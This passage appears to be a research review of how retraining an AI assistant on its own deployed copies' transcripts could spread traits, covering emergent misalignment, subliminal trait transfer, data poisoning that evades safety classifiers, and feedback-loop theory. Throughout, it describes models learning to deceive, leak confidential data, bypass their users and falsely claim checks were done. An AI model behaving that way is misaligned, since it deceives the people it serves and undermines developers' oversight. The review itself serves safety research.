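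To a first approximation, each training step moves the weights along a gradient *g*, the direction in which the transcript's text becomes more probable fastest. If *g*′ is the gradient for some other answer in some other situation, the step changes the log-probability of that answer by

η *g* · *g*′

where η is the size of the step. Treating conflicts separately means assuming that this product is zero.

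Suppose retraining on padded claims adds 1 to the log-odds of telling the user, which takes B from 30% to 54%. Suppose also that the same updates have 30% as much effect when a copy notices that a supplier has billed twice. The chance that the copy tells the user about the bill then rises from 30% to 37%, although no transcript mentions a supplier. Even with an overlap of only 2%, a thousand transcripts have as much effect as 20 transcripts about the situation itself.

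### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Researchers take a model that has had ordinary safety training and fine-tune it on programming tasks where the answers contain insecure code and don't warn about it. They then ask the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data.

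In control runs, the model behaved well on the same questions after training on secure code, and also after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. One explanation suggested by these results is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character. Providing unsafe code without mentioning that it is unsafe is more typical of a careless or malicious assistant than of a helpful one, so training can reduce the loss by making that whole character more probable. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn this general change more easily than one confined to the subject of the training data.

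Transcripts of padded claims could have a similar effect. A conscientious assistant might report such a claim to the finance office, but so might one that tends to go behind its user's back. If training strengthened the habit of bypassing users, copies might start doing so in matters unrelated to money.

To test how far the effect spreads, Askin and colleagues crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate model on harmful examples from each of the 12 combinations and tested every model on all 12. Misbehaviour spread easily between subjects and less easily between tasks, though it spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Models also gave more harmful answers to prompts that left more room for a plausible one. By analogy, retraining on padded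 claims would be more likely to change what the mail assistant does about a double-billed supplier than how it summarises an expense report.

Examples within a single dataset also differ greatly in influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored 5,900 examples of bad advice by comparing each one's gradient with the gradient of the misaligned behaviour. After training on one selected 5% of the examples, up to 60% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with only 20% after training on a different 5%. Training on the full dataset of bad career advice made 45% of answers misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth lowered that to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

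*Concept Influence* (2026) similarly reports that training on the top 10 to 20% of examples sometimes misaligned a model more than training on the full mixed dataset. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples varied from one model to another, and that a classifier trained to spot harmful text only partly identified them. Counting the transcripts that contain a resolution is therefore a poor way to estimate its effect on the rest of the model's behaviour.

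### How often it happens

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two results, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training a little. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

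Stopping the training early often avoided the problem. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the task performance and no significant misalignment. The researchers could not access GPT-4o's checkpoints, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept nearly all of its task performance.

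These results are less reassuring for a large commercial assistant. Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and early stopping never prevented this while preserving 90% of task performance. Their test questions are about harm and safety, which is close to what the medical data teaches, so some of the measured misalignment is a direct result of the training content rather than a surprising side effect.

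The same closeness may explain a less hopeful finding. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its training data better. For a model trained on risky financial advice, none of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave an equally good fit with clearly less misalignment. A developer can probably avoid the unwanted behaviour by stopping training early when that behaviour is remote from the lesson, as with code. This may not work for a model that learns to bypass the user over expenses, because that is close to bypassing the user over anything else.

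Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. One dataset used the most upvoted answer to each question, and another used the most downvoted. Both made the models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a stronger effect. The misalignment from upvoted answers suggests that some of the damage comes from narrow fine-tuning itself, whatever the quality of the answers.

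### Training against what a model believes

The training data need not contain anything harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues reported training Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the most extreme. The model lost little of its general ability. It gave wrong answers when asked to write them, but when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the correct ones higher probabilities.

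The researchers then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events whose true outcome the model already strongly favoured. For each event they made two datasets with the same false outcome. They made the first by telling the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the second by describing a world in which the outcome was true and tracing its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so only questions and answers remained. The second dataset, built on a coherent story, caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 facts.

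A probe of the model's internal activity indicated how strongly the model still believed the true version of each fact after training. The strength of this belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions. Asserting something while representing it as false therefore seems to cause the misalignment, though the evidence is a correlation over a dozen facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset.

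Most transcripts should be safe from this problem, since copies usually write what the model takes to be true. One exception is a copy's false reassurance that it has checked the month's claims. The copy has no record of any check, and the sentence contains nothing a filter would flag as harmful. Rewritten answers could be another exception, if a reviewer replaces A with B and the model's other training still favours A. Applying the finding to rewritten answers extends it from facts to values, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test.

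### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it, unlike in emergent misalignment, where a reader can see the fault in the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. After the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those answers, the student favours cats more than before when asked about animals.

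The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same starting model, and a simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' argument shows why. Suppose both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's training has moved its weights by a small amount *d*. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Training the student to match them by least squares moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that movement with *d* is

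η‖*Jd*‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. The argument does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait.

Deployed copies always share a starting model, but *d* is zero between them and only their contexts differ. A difference in context can be enough to transfer a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a system prompt that gives a model a trait works mostly by adding one direction to the model's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its answers eliminated nearly all transfer, and adding it without the prompt produced transfer. So if a copy that handles mail has a note in its context saying its user is relaxed about rules, it could leave a trace of that attitude in transcripts about scheduling.

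Whether the next model can pick up the trace depends partly on how the developer builds it. The next model shares the copies' starting point if the developer continues from the deployed model or restarts from the same base, but not if the developer trains a new model from scratch. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared such cases by training small Pythia models, with 160 million parameters, on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal.

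| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a starting model helps a great deal, but transfer can occur without it. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights. The paper also argues that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, but Tang and colleagues found that some transfer survived when they replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher did. The random lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in larger OLMo models. *Cross-Trait Transfer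 in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that acquire traits related to the teacher's, so the trait may also change during transfer.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passes between models, just as a harmless fondness for an animal does. Their teachers, built from Llama 3.1 8B, gave misaligned answers 83% of the time, and their students began at about 7%. Students that imitated the teachers' answers to a broad set of harmless prompts reached 58%. Those that imitated answers to mathematics problems reached 26%, despite having more than six times as many examples per pass. In a separate test, a teacher scored text that a differently misaligned model had written, and the student's faults resembled the teacher's rather than those of the model that wrote the text. The teacher seems to determine which traits the student picks up, and the text seems to determine how strongly.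 Ordinary conversation, which makes up much of a transcript pool, appears to pass on more of a trait than mathematics does.

### When the harmful actions are removed

A developer who dislikes resolution C might delete the reports to the finance office and keep the rest of those copies' work. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested something similar on records of AI agents using software tools. In some records the agent did harmful things, such as slowing down another program or using resources without permission. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of each kind and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated office.

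| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Records written to be harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with those actions removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Something else in the records must have carried the tendency, perhaps the order of the steps or the choice of tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records and a Llama model learned from them, so this transfer did not depend on a shared starting model. Harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to less leaking (11.0%) than Gemini's.

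The experiment covers only one student model and one version of each test prompt, and the retrained models did not scheme in the other scenarios Dixit tried. More than a third of the rise also occurred with records that were harmless from the start. But the result fits a finding from Anthropic's production training that Askin and colleagues cite, in which removing the cheating episodes from the data did not remove the misalignment they had caused.

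### What has been tested on mixed data

Most of this research uses data that is far more uniform than a pool of transcripts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) catalogues 49 fine-tuning datasets, 41 of which reportedly cause emergent misalignment. For its experiments, it picked 13 with at least 4,000 examples each and used the most overt version available. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that even reformatting the prompts without changing their content could greatly change how strongly a dataset misaligned a model.

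Three groups have mixed bad examples with ordinary ones. Dubiński and colleagues added insecure code to helpful chat, and poisonous fish recipes to normal recipes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to a general instruction dataset. They also ran the test closest to pooled retraining, in which an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B talked with simulated therapy users, some of whom wanted approval for harmful plans. They then trained the assistant on the 10,000 conversations that these users rated highest. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, added flattering answers to UltraChat, a public collection of general conversations.

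| Mixture | Share of bad examples or users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in helpful chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | 5% and up | At 20%, almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 22% (GPT-4o) and 31% (GPT-4.1) when prompts ask for code-like formatting |
| Poisonous fish recipes (Dubiński and colleagues) | 10–30% | None on ordinary questions; at 20%, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests about a boring fishing trip |
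| Bad medical advice (Hu and colleagues) | 1–50% | At 1%, a quarter less honesty in Qwen2.5-7B; no clear rise in Llama's deception below 30% |
| Biased therapy users (Hu and colleagues) | 5–100% | Deception of 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with a tenth, 28.8% with a fifth and 33.5% with half |
| Flattery in UltraChat (Chen and colleagues) | 10–50% | Slightly more kinds of failure as the share rises |

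The code and recipe results are the most worrying because dilution hid the problem without removing it. GPT-4o still looked normal on ordinary questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Mixing in harmless data removed the contradictions in Graham and colleagues' economics fine-tunes, but their test would not have caught a fault that appears only in a particular context. A developer who tested the mail assistant only on general questions might see nothing wrong while copies misbehaved in conversations that looked like office mail.

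Hu and colleagues' figures are weaker than their summary implies. They say that a tenth of users being biased is enough to misalign the assistant, but deception was lower when a fifth were biased than when a tenth were, so a difference of two or three points may be noise. The rise when half or all of the users were biased is more convincing. Chen and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per dataset and measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in conversation.

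Good examples can also change behaviour they do not mention. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, training a misaligned model on aligned examples from almost any subject and task brought its misaligned answers close to zero. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result on ordinary questions after training on 10,000 helpful examples, although about 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. A broad pool of mostly decent transcripts should therefore undo much of the harm done by a few bad ones.

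Because the copies wrote the transcripts themselves, training on them should cause less emergent misalignment, since text that is already probable under the model produces small updates. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, each with an instruction to lie attached, and found that its own answers caused less misalignment than another model's. The rates were 12% and 22% when the test included the same instruction. The same comparison on Qwen3-32B showed no benefit. But the shared origin should strengthen subliminal learning, because a student learns most from a teacher with the same starting model.

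None of these mixtures contains several defensible ways to resolve the same conflict or consists of real users' transcripts. Nearly all of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about reward training. Each experiment also ran for only one generation. The proportions are much higher than a developer would probably face. The mail assistant's 200 C transcripts would make up 0.01% of a pool of two million, a hundredth of the smallest share in the table.

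## What repeated retraining converges to in theory

Small effects compound over many generations of retraining, and the final mix of answers depends on how the developer runs the loop. If transcripts are plentiful and nobody selects among them, the 60/30/10 split in the mail example stays the same. If transcripts are scarce, chance eventually eliminates all but one answer. Anchor data pull the copies towards whatever those data show, and selecting transcripts by user approval pulls them towards the answer users like best.

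The table shows the split (A/B/C) under three of these conditions. In the anchor column, a tenth of the examples of padded claims come from the developer and always show B. In the approval column, users' approval is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, and each generation continues from the one before.

| Generation | No selection | One-tenth anchor data | Approval, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/30/10 | 60/30/10 | 60/30/10 |
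| 1 | 60/30/10 | 54/37/9 | 36/59/5 |
| 2 | 60/30/10 | 49/43/8 | 15/83/2 |
| 5 | 60/30/10 | 35/59/6 | B at 99.5% |
| 10 | 60/30/10 | 21/76/3 | B above 99.99% |

All of these figures assume an ideal learner.

### Plenty of data and no selection

An ideal imitator reproduces the proportion of each behavior in its training data. If those data are an unbiased record of what the last generation did, the next generation behaves the same way. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) derives as a special case that a language model trained only on its own output does not change. Restarting training and continuing from the last generation give the same result here, because training ends at the proportions in the data wherever it began.

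However, nothing returns the split to 60/30/10 once it changes. If a faulty filter shifts it to 50/40/10 in one generation, later generations stay at 50/40/10 after the developer repairs the filter. A small bias that recurs in every generation does more damage. Suppose the copies always run at a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1. The first generation raises A only from 60% to about 62.5%, but each later generation shifts the split further toward A, and after ten generations A has about 88%, B 12% and C 0.5%.

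### Drift

Real samples are finite, so the shares also move by chance. The standard model for this is the Wright-Fisher model from population genetics, which fills each new generation by drawing at random from the previous one. *How individuals change language* (2021) applies it to the spread of linguistic habits, and notes that many different accounts of who copies whom lead to the same pattern of descent. *Structural Drift* (2012) also suggests replacing gene variants with linguistic features when studying chains of learners.

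Suppose each generation learns from *n* transcripts of padded claims. C's share may rise or fall in any one round, but its expected value stays at 10%. If random sampling continues for long enough, one answer takes over completely, because an answer that drops to zero no longer appears in the transcripts and can't return. C's expected share is still 10% at that point, so C must take over in one run out of ten on average. In general, an answer's chance of taking over equals its starting share.

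Convergence takes a long time. At the start, two copies picked at random disagree 54% of the time. Each generation multiplies that figure, on average, by 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of transcripts. With 100 transcripts, it halves in about 69 generations, or more than 11 years if each generation takes two months. With 10,000 transcripts, it halves in about 6,900 generations. Copies with long memories would speed this up, because their transcripts contain fewer independent decisions.

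Rare answers are at risk much sooner. An answer expected to appear once in the sample, such as one that one copy in 10,000 gives when there are 10,000 transcripts, has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. A real network would probably keep a small chance of giving the lost answer, because it has learned from similar situations and from its original training text, so "lost" here means too rare for anyone to see.

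### How anchor data hold a model in place

Hardt's main result for language models concerns a mixture. In each generation, a fraction λ of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source with proportions P*. If P₀ is the original model's split, then after *t* generations

Pₜ − P* = λᵗ (P₀ − P*)

With λ = 0.9, the gap to the anchor shrinks by a tenth each round, and 35% of it remains after ten rounds. In the table, the anchor always shows B, so A falls from 60% to 21%. Anchor data can also preserve a disagreement instead of ending it. If the anchor itself splits 60/30/10, the copies stay at that split and return to it after a disturbance.

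The fresh fraction can shrink over time, as long as the sum of the fractions grows without limit. If the fraction starts at a tenth and halves every generation, the sum never exceeds a fifth, and about 81% of the original gap never closes.

Keeping old data slows the process. Many developers add each round's data to a growing pool, so each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. If every round adds *r* units of anchor data and *g* units of model output, Hardt shows that the gap shrinks in proportion to *t* to the power −*r*/(*r* + *g*), where *t* is the number of rounds. Suppose a tenth of each addition is anchor data, and the first pool is as large as one addition. Then 81% of the gap remains after ten rounds and 66% after a hundred. If the developer had discarded the old data each round, about 0.003% would remain after a hundred rounds.

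Anchor data also limit drift. Suppose each generation trains on 90 model transcripts and 10 anchor examples that split 60/30/10. The share of A still varies, typically within about 10 points of 60%, but A and C can no longer disappear permanently by chance.

Hardt adds a way to calculate the loop's end point before the loop reaches it. In the anchor column, B rises from 30% to 37% and then to 43.3%, so the second step is 0.9 times the first. If each later step is also 0.9 times the one before it, the remaining steps add up to 56.7 points, so B ends at 100%. The calculation fails if the anchor or the mixing fraction changes from round to round.

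### The learner's own bias

A model's earlier training can have an effect similar to that of anchor data. Psychologists studied this before language models existed, when studying how languages change as each generation learns from the last. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (2020) compares this generational learning to repeatedly retraining a machine-learning model.

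*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner begins with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It observes data from the previous learner, updates those probabilities, draws one hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. In the long run, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed and however much data each learner passes on.

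Suppose there are only two possible rules, "tell the user" and "stay silent", and every learner starts with a 60% prior probability on "tell the user". A copy breaks its rule 5% of the time, and each learner sees one transcript. Bayes' rule implies that a learner whose teacher has the "tell the user" rule switches to silence 7.9% of the time, while one whose teacher has the "stay silent" rule switches to telling 11.8% of the time. Switches in the two directions balance when 60% of learners have the "tell the user" rule (0.118 / (0.118 + 0.079)), which matches the prior. Each generation closes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the current share and 60%. With more transcripts per learner, switches become rarer and the chain approaches the same 60% more slowly.

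Griffiths and Kalish explain the result by showing that the chain is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The chain alternates between drawing data given a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis given data. Repeating these steps reproduces the joint distribution of hypotheses and data, in which the hypotheses have their prior probabilities.

The outcome changes if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. In the same example with two transcripts per learner, a learner who sees one of each kind has evenly balanced evidence and always picks telling, which the prior favors. A 60% prior lean toward telling then becomes 97.5% in the long run, and so would a 51% lean. With one transcript per learner there are no ties, and the chain settles at 50%. Choosing the most probable hypothesis exaggerates the prior when the data often don't settle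 which hypothesis is right.

Restarting every generation from the same base model comes closest to this chain, because each generation begins with the same leanings. If the developer continues from the last model, those leanings change every time and the theorem no longer applies. Even with restarts, thousands of transcripts about one conflict would largely outweigh the prior, so the prior should have the most influence on conflicts that few copies encounter. *When extremists win* (2017) reports simulations in which learners had different priors and those with the most extreme priors distorted the whole chain. This could matter to a developer who changes base models between generations.

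Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, studied a case closer to pooled transcripts, in which each learner heard from several teachers but still had to settle on one rule. With the same 60% prior and 5% error rate, when both rules started out equally common and each learner saw three examples, 98% of the population ended up with the rule the prior favoured. But if that rule began with less than about 45% of the population, the other rule became dominant. A learner who sees two examples of one rule and one of the other treats the odds as 19 to 1 for the first rule before taking the prior into account, so the majority grows in each generation.

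Imitation training doesn't force a model to pick one rule. The model in the Alice and Bob experiment kept both characters, and Smith concedes that learners may behave differently if they know their teachers differ. His result better describes a developer who reads a batch of transcripts, decides which rule the copies seem to follow, and writes that rule into the specification.

### Approval, generation after generation

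Applying the reward formula again to 36/59/5 gives about 15/83/2. Over *t* rounds, the formula multiplies each answer's original share by e^(*tr*/β) before rescaling, so five rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. Approval compounds in this way when each generation's penalty measures distance from the previous generation's model. If the developer instead restarts from the original model each time and measures the penalty from there, every generation gives 36/59/5, provided users' opinions stay the same.

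A developer can select for approval without a reward model. Image generators often show a user four pictures and keep the one the user chooses, and later models train on the chosen pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. The model produces *K* options, a user picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, and the next model imitates the picks. With very large *K*, each round has the same effect as the reward formula with β = 1. With small *K*, the change is smaller because no answer's share can grow more than *K*-fold in a round. If users with the preferences that gave 36/59/5 chose between only two options, the first generation would split about 51/41/8.

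Ferbach and colleagues prove that if retraining continues on curated output alone, the average reward rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero. The proof requires the reward to be fixed and bounded, and the original model to give some probability to the answers with the highest reward. Under these conditions, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to those answers. If A and B tied for the highest approval, C would disappear and the copies would settle at 67/33/0, keeping A and B in their original two-to-one ratio. In each round, the average reward rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the reward.

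In theory, the winning answer can start out very rare. Suppose one copy in 10,000 puts a line in the weekly summary, and users give that an approval score of 0.9. At β = 0.5, this answer gains on B by a factor of e^0.2 per generation and overtakes it after about 40 generations. But there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear in the first 10,000 transcripts, in which case the model never learns it. Drift matters most when an answer is this rare, because it can remove a promising answer before approval makes it common.

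With no anchor data, tiny differences in approval also decide the outcome. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the end point is unstable under small changes in the reward. If users give A 0.50 and B 0.51, the model eventually produces only B, and swapping the scores makes it produce only A. Measurement error alone could reverse a gap that small.

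Zhao and colleagues show that anchor data remove this instability. When users choose among *K* options, an anchor share above (*K* − 1)/*K* guarantees a single end point that changes only slightly with the reward. This threshold is half the data for pairs and three-quarters for sets of four, though smaller shares may also work.

Approval still shifts the mix when training includes anchor data. Suppose the anchor keeps the original 60/30/10 split and users choose from very large sets, with preferences as in the table. A and C survive, but B settles at about 55% if half the data are anchor data and at about 90% if a tenth are.

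### When users want different things

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let a fraction *q* of the picks follow one reward and the rest follow another. For large sets of options, each answer's share changes by the factor

*q* e^(r₁)/Z₁ + (1 − *q*) e^(r₂)/Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the current copies. As one group's favourite becomes common, that group's average rises and its favourite gains less from each pick. This leaves room for the other group's favourite. If each group's picks do almost nothing for the other's favourite, the shares settle at *q* and 1 − *q*.

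Weak preferences shift this balance towards the majority. For example, 55% of users might favour answer A and 45% answer B, with no other answers available. If users choose their favourite 88% of the time, the formula gives A a long-run share of 57%. If they choose it only 73% of the time, A's share rises to 61%. When preferences are equally strong on both sides, the minority's answer survives only if the rate at which users choose their favourite is higher than the majority's share of users. At a rate of 88%, the answer favoured by a 10% minority would therefore disappear completely, because the majority's share is 90%. Falahati and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with images, where a 40/60 division of preferences kept much more variety than a 30/70 one.

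They call the mixture a fair compromise because it solves a weighted version of the bargaining problem that the mathematician John Nash posed. This fairness applies to each group as a whole. If the copies split 55/45 and the context doesn't reveal what a user wants, only about half of users get the answer they favour (0.55² + 0.45²). Like pairwise comparisons, the solution does not reflect how much each group stands to gain.

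The result depends on each pick following one person's taste. If a developer first fits a single reward model to everyone's choices, each answer again has one score, and one answer eventually wins. Zhao and colleagues also allow tastes to vary, but their model draws a separate random taste for each option instead of applying one user's taste to the whole set. Their process again ends with the highest-scoring answers.

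Some users may deliberately choose bad outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a rival company that pays people to do this. The model still improves for genuine users if the hostile users' choices tend to agree with theirs, but it may stop improving if the choices conflict. Wei and Zhang also show that adding real data is not always a sufficient defence.

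Their update rule is the same as Falahati and colleagues', with the hostile users as the second group, so the mechanism that protects a minority taste also protects an attack. Suppose a tenth of the picks come from employees who pad their claims and always choose silence, while everyone else likes B as much as in the table. A would then keep about 14% of the copies indefinitely. The formula is the same for a sincere minority and a dishonest one, so the developer has to judge which it is.

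### When users get used to the model

Users may also come to like what the model already does. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences move towards the model's average output after every round. Without anchor data, the model can end up giving only one answer, which users have come to prefer. This can happen with any of the distinct answers, and the model settles on whichever one has a large enough early advantage.

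A small change to the mail example shows how the outcome can differ when tastes aren't fixed. Suppose approval starts at 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C, with β = 0.5. If approval stays fixed, B overtakes A in the seventh generation and eventually takes everything. If each answer's approval instead moves halfway towards its current share after every round, A's large initial share lifts its approval to 0.50 after the first round, while B's falls to 0.39. A stays ahead from then on and wins.

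In the second version, users have learned to like silence because most copies were silent at the start, so their approval is weak evidence of what they would have chosen with more experience of B. A developer looking only at satisfaction might still consider either version a success, because final approval in both is as high as the available answers allow.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough anchor data, retraining converges to the same end point from any starting point. Their proof requires an impractical amount, more than 99.7% anchor data even when users' choices are only moderately sensitive to their tastes (a setting of 1 in the model). This requirement covers the worst case. In their image experiments, 90% was enough to keep the classes close to even, although the users were much more sensitive.

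### Whether a contested value has a stable signal

Hardt is more optimistic about feedback loops. His paper is about performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data that developers later use to retrain it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces would yield the same model. Earlier theorems mostly showed that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when the model's influence on the data is small.

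Hardt allows that influence to be large. For example, a video site might predict how long people will watch each video and promote those with high predictions. The average watch time is α*f** + β*f*, where *f** is the stable signal (here, the video's quality), *f* is the current prediction, and α and β are their weights. This β measures feedback and is unrelated to the penalty in the reward formula. If β is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to *f** multiplied by α/(1 − β). If β is 1 or more, predictions can grow without limit, but a penalty on large predictions prevents this. The final predictions may then be on the wrong scale, but they rank the videos by quality.

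In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated retraining still settles on quality. This is a reason to doubt that feedback loops always amplify a model's early mistakes. However, the theorem assumes that a stable signal like quality exists. Receipts may provide one for whether an employee padded a claim, since that is a question of fact. It is much less clear what would provide one for what the assistant should do next, which is a question of priorities.

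Fresh human writing is one candidate for an anchor, but it contains many views about loyalty and fraud, so at best it would anchor the model to a mixture of them. It is also becoming less independent, since people write with AI and web data include other models' output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's text. With enough real data in both, training still converges to a stable point, but more human curation of one model can make that model worse by its own users' standards. This happens because the curation also changes the other model, whose text the first model then trains on.

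User approval is another candidate, and it may be very stable. If people consistently enjoy reassurance, retraining will reliably teach the model to reassure them. The theorem applies equally to a lasting taste for flattery and a lasting difference in quality, so convergence is not evidence that the result is good.

That leaves the developer's specification. If it calls for B, and the developer adds examples of B to every round, the model moves towards B at the rate in Hardt's formula. It would move towards A just as reliably if the developer chose A. Two further conditions apply. The first is that the anchor must include the situation in question, because the formula works context by context. If no anchor example involves a padded claim, then λ is 1 for padded claims, and an ideal learner's behaviour on them doesn't change, however much other anchor data there is. Examples of similar conflicts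 may help a real network through overlapping gradients, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The other condition is that no steady pressure opposes the anchor. Suppose the specification calls for silence, anchor examples showing A always make up a tenth of the training data, and users choose from large sets with the approval figures in the table. With the anchor alone, every copy would end up at A. With users' choices also shaping the data, the shares settle at about 14% for A and 86% for B. To eliminate B, the developer would have to raise the anchor examples to about 70% of the training data on padded claims.

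## What experiments on repeated retraining found

Researchers have repeatedly retrained models on text the models generated, for ten or twenty generations and in one case nightly for a year. Imitation training without selection mostly preserved or weakened a model's traits, and it made rare forms of language rarer. Preference training strengthened some traits each round, as long as each generation continued from the last. Models improved when researchers selected transcripts using a reliable check, but selecting transcripts in which users expressed thanks often ruined them. No experiment has tested how a split such as 60/30/10 among copies that resolve the same conflict differently would change over many generations.

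### Imitation without selection

Early studies of repeated retraining focused on the variety of model output. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained language models on logic expressions the models had generated, which a program could check for correctness. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the decline without stopping it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature*. When each model trains on the previous one's output, the rare parts of the distribution disappear and the range of outputs shrinks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding model output to the original human data instead of replacing it. Assuming the original data is replaced is harsher, and less realistic for a company that still has its old training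 data.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked whether a particular trait grows. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families one of seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call bliss
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misalignment, in the form of risky advice
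- misanthropy
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares

The researchers first trained a model on a small set of examples of the trait. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the main imitation runs, every generation restarted from the original model, so the trait could pass between generations only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if a model from the fourth generation or later scored at least 15 points above the seed model, a margin meant to exceed the noise in the scoring.

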